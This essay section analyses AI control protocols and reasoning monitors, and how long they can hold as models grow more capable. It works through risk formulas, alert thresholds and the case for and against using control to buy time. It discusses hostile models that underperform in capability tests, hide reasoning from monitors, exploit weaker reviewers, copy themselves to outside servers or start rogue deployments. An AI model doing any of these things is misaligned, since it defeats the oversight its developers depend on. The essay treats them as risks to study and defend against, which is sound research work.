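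Monitors of actions and monitors of reasoning can fail for different reasons, as Astra's opposite results show. A single monitor that reads both may lose some of that independence, because a bad argument in the reasoning can mislead it. This happened when Anthropic tested a monitor on the Mythos 5 incident. A developer could have a second monitor read only the actions.

The hardest question is how far monitoring can reach, because the evidence it relies on is shrinking as models become more capable of harm. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a possible remedy. The method rewards reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's output, so that reading the reasoning helps predict what the model will do. No monitor judges the reasoning, so the model can't earn a reward by learning a monitor's blind spots. The method improved monitorability in three test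 models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that researchers had trained against a monitor.

Mutual information alone doesn't require text that people can read, since a private code could predict the output just as well. Developers would have to check readability separately. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy way to do this, in which another model scores how legible the reasoning is and how completely it covers what a reader needs. Developers would also have to keep those scores out of training, because rewarding a model for high legibility scores would again train it to satisfy a monitor.

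## Control protocols: can a measure that assumes a hostile AI outlast its growth?

If developers can't reliably read a model's intentions, they can plan as though they were as bad as possible. Control protocols do this by restricting the model's access, having people or other models review its work, and keeping the ability to stop it. Shah and colleagues treat these protocols as a second line of defense, in case training fails to give the model good goals.

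Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, divides the risk in a similar way. A model does harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds, so

*P*(harm) = *P*(attempt) × *P*(success | attempt)

Suppose developers estimate a 1 percent chance that a model will try to cause harm and a 5 percent chance that an attempt would succeed. The risk is then 0.05 percent. If the model had only pretended to behave well in tests and was certain to try, the risk would be 5 percent. Developers who rely on control assume from the start that the model will try, and they work on reducing the chance that it succeeds, so their estimate doesn't depend on judging the model's motives correctly.

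This assumes the worst about the model's motives but not about its ability. The second factor stays low only while the model can't get around its limits. A main claim of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was that its model had limited ability to reason without leaving readable traces and to carry out long software tasks. By April, Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic examined, and the company wrote that it couldn't rule out any of them on the basis of limited access alone.

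Anthropic also judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far but riskier than earlier ones, because it was more capable and worked with less supervision. Both can be true under the formula, since the risk rises by half if a new model is half as likely to attempt harm but three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that its current level of protection wouldn't keep the risk low and that it would have to improve its protections faster.

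### Three ways to outgrow a safeguard

Garrabrant named this problem in his 2018 essay *Robustness to Scale*. A design is robust to scale if it still works, or at least fails gracefully, when the abilities of the system or its parts change. He distinguishes three forms.

Robustness to scaling up means that safety doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant suggests imagining that the AI fully maximized whatever it is optimizing for. In one of his examples of failure, which resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, a more capable AI finds a way around restrictions its designers added. A control protocol can fail in the same way, because it doesn't change whatever goals the model may have.

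Robustness to scaling down means that safety doesn't depend on the AI being capable enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts on its predictions. If it predicts badly, its errors may multiply until it is pursuing a more or less random goal. In a control protocol, the reviewer has to be capable enough, since a model that can't follow a piece of code can't usefully approve it. Developers can test the reviewer's ability before they rely on it. *Robustness to scaling down*, a 2022 essay, connects this kind of robustness with the broader aim that no single part of a design should be able to fail catastrophically. If the reviewer crashes, for instance, the AI should stop working instead of carrying on without review.

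A system is robust to relative scale if its safety doesn't depend on two parts being about equally capable. If one part suggests plans and another checks them, a much stronger suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between an AI and its overseer widens, and they plan to use AI for some of the supervision so that it improves as the models do. But developers who assume that their strongest model is hostile have little reason to trust an equally strong reviewer, and an older model, which may be easier to trust, falls further behind with each release.

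Garrabrant thought people might have to depend on systems that aren't very robust to scale and "be careful not to push them too far." Shah and colleagues openly accept that their approach doesn't have to withstand arbitrarily capable systems, because they expect AI capabilities to grow without large jumps as computing and research effort increase. That would let them prepare for the next few steps and find their mistakes along the way, though they don't assume the steps will be slow.

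### Would anyone know?

Developers who rely on a control measure need to know how close a model is to the point where the measure may no longer be enough. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one such point at the level of stealth and awareness of its own situation where, without further protection, the company can't rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically reassesses the risk, including the risk from internal use. For more dangerous levels, such as the ability to automate the work of any of its AI research teams, Google also sets slightly lower alert thresholds, in case a model reaches the level itself before the next full assessment.

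How much lower the alert thresholds should be depends on how fast models improve. Suppose ability doubles every four months and the company tests for it every six. Ability then grows about 2.8-fold between tests, so the alert has to come when a model is at 35 percent of the limit. If the tests might show only half of a model's true ability, the alert has to come at a measured 18 percent. If ability starts doubling every two months, those figures fall to 12.5 and about 6 percent. Real ability isn't a single number, and Google doesn't publish a calculation like this. It does say that it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

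A threshold is useless if the tests stop detecting progress, which has already begun to happen. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report on an internal model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities."

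A hostile model could deliberately do badly in tests of its ability, which would make the limit look further away than it is. So developers who set *P*(attempt) to 1 still need some assurance that the model was trying in those tests.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of the August report, says the most important claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. Many of the other claims depend on this one because they treat the absence of observed misconduct as evidence that there is little to observe. That evidence gets weaker as a model gets better at hiding. Suppose developers see a 5 percent chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals. If such a model would escape notice only 5 percent of the time, a clean record lowers that chance to about 0.3 percent. If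 it would escape notice 90 percent of the time, the same record lowers the chance only to about 4.5 percent.

Anthropic has revised its judgment at least once. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing the uncertainty raised by the year's cybersecurity incidents. A careful company should respond this way, but the revision came after the incidents.

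Outsiders can help assess AI companies' controls. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR considered whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

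METR expected that second finding to weaken substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. An assessment like this is therefore good evidence about the spring of 2026, but much less so about the following winter. Participation was also voluntary. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so one with worse results could have kept them out of the report. Since April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has allowed the trust that helps oversee the company to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers, which makes such checks depend a little less on management's goodwill.

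### The case for buying time

The dispute is about whether a control measure counts as progress if it works only up to some level of AI ability. Nobody involved expects today's controls to work forever.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the fullest general case that control measures can remain useful as AI grows more capable. His *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety research but can't disempower humanity, given the limits people have placed on them. Better limits widen this range. Developers would try to reach it, stay there as long as possible, and use the AI to improve alignment methods, estimates of risk and the world's defenses.

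He contrasts two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely speeds up safety work, which lets them use more capable AI safely. If AI labor speeds up only the first loop, he thinks safety work will probably fall behind unless people slow development a lot. On this view, control matters because it lets the second loop start before anyone has solved alignment.

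How much time control buys depends on the first loop. If a model's ability is *A*, the limit is *L* and ability doubles every *d* months, the time left is

*T* = *d* × log₂(*L*/*A*)

If a model has an eighth of the capability its controls can withstand, and capability doubles every four months, developers have a year before models reach that limit. Controls that hold against a model twice as capable add four months. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every two months, developers starting with the same model have six months, and doubling the limit adds only two. They would have to keep making larger improvements to gain the same amount of time.

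Developers may also learn from a model's attempts to get around their controls. Anthropic thinks that if Mythos Preview tried to copy itself to an outside server, the reduction in risk from catching it would arguably outweigh the damage it could do if it succeeded. This argument depends on the model being too weak to do much after escaping.

### The case against relying on it

Yudkowsky's objection to plans that depend on surviving early failures applies especially to control measures. A control measure has its longest clean record just before the model becomes capable enough to defeat it. By then the company has probably given the model more work and more access because of that record. If the model can do irreversible damage, the company may not get a second try.

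Carlsmith takes much of this seriously. He grants that there may be no stage at which an AI is capable enough to transform safety research but unable to defeat the limits placed on it, or that development may pass through that stage in a few weeks. A hostile model might also sabotage safety research while doing its other work well, and people may not be able to tell good alignment research from bad. He worries that the approach could make people complacent or give companies an excuse to race ahead, and he thinks any plan to race toward dangerous capabilities and stop at the last moment deserves suspicion. He doesn't expect limits on what an AI can do to be enough for superintelligence, so he thinks safety will eventually depend on the AI having good motives.

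Others oppose even starting to use AI for alignment work. Carlsmith cites Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that people need alignment before they can safely use AI to work on it. He also cites MIRI's leaders, who held, at least in early 2024, that people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the enhanced people.

The two sides disagree about how control affects developers' willingness to stop, and an example with invented numbers illustrates why this matters. Suppose developers have a 40 percent chance of finding something better in the time that control buys. If they don't find it, they stop half the time and otherwise go on to build a model that defeats the controls and causes a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. Suppose that without controls, the same developers would have been frightened enough to stop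 60 percent of the time. The chance of disaster would then have been 40 percent, so control has helped. But if a year of clean records under control makes them stop only 20 percent of the time, the chance of disaster with control rises to 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent, and they would have been safer without it.

The argument for using control to gain time holds only if the useful range of ability exists and lasts long enough, developers can get honest safety work from a model they don't trust, and they notice the limit coming and stop. The argument fails if any of these conditions is false. To show that control is worse than nothing, critics must also show that it leads developers to go further than they otherwise would have. That is hard to show for companies that would have built the same models anyway.

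The condition that developers will stop has the least support so far. When Anthropic published the August report, it had no plans to release its internal Model 2, but an unreleased model can still work inside the company, where several of the risks in these reports begin. Anthropic has since said that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities, and that it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing development. A company that stopped alone might only lose its lead, which is why Carlsmith later wrote the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

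### A measure with an expiry date

Control does well on several of the six questions. It needs little secrecy, since telling a model which permissions it lacks doesn't grant them. Withholding access can also remove something that many harmful plans need, whereas review stops only the actions that the reviewer recognizes as harmful.

Control and alignment training may be less independent than they seem. Control doesn't rely on the model's goals, so it should fail for different reasons than alignment training does. But Anthropic uses tests of covert ability in estimating both how likely a model is to attempt harm and how likely it is to succeed. If those tests understate what the model can do, both estimates will be too low.

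A jailbreaker has to find the time or money that makes up the attack budget *b*, but a hostile model's budget is largely its own ability, which the developer is spending billions to increase. A control measure can therefore fail without anyone having weakened it, because the developer can raise *b* while the function *S*(*b*) stays the same.

A developer can therefore sensibly claim only that a control measure works for models up to a stated level of capability. Anthropic's first sabotage risk report did something like this, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by extending its argument to future models only within a specified scope. If the company's tests can no longer show that a new model falls within that scope, the argument doesn't cover it, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.
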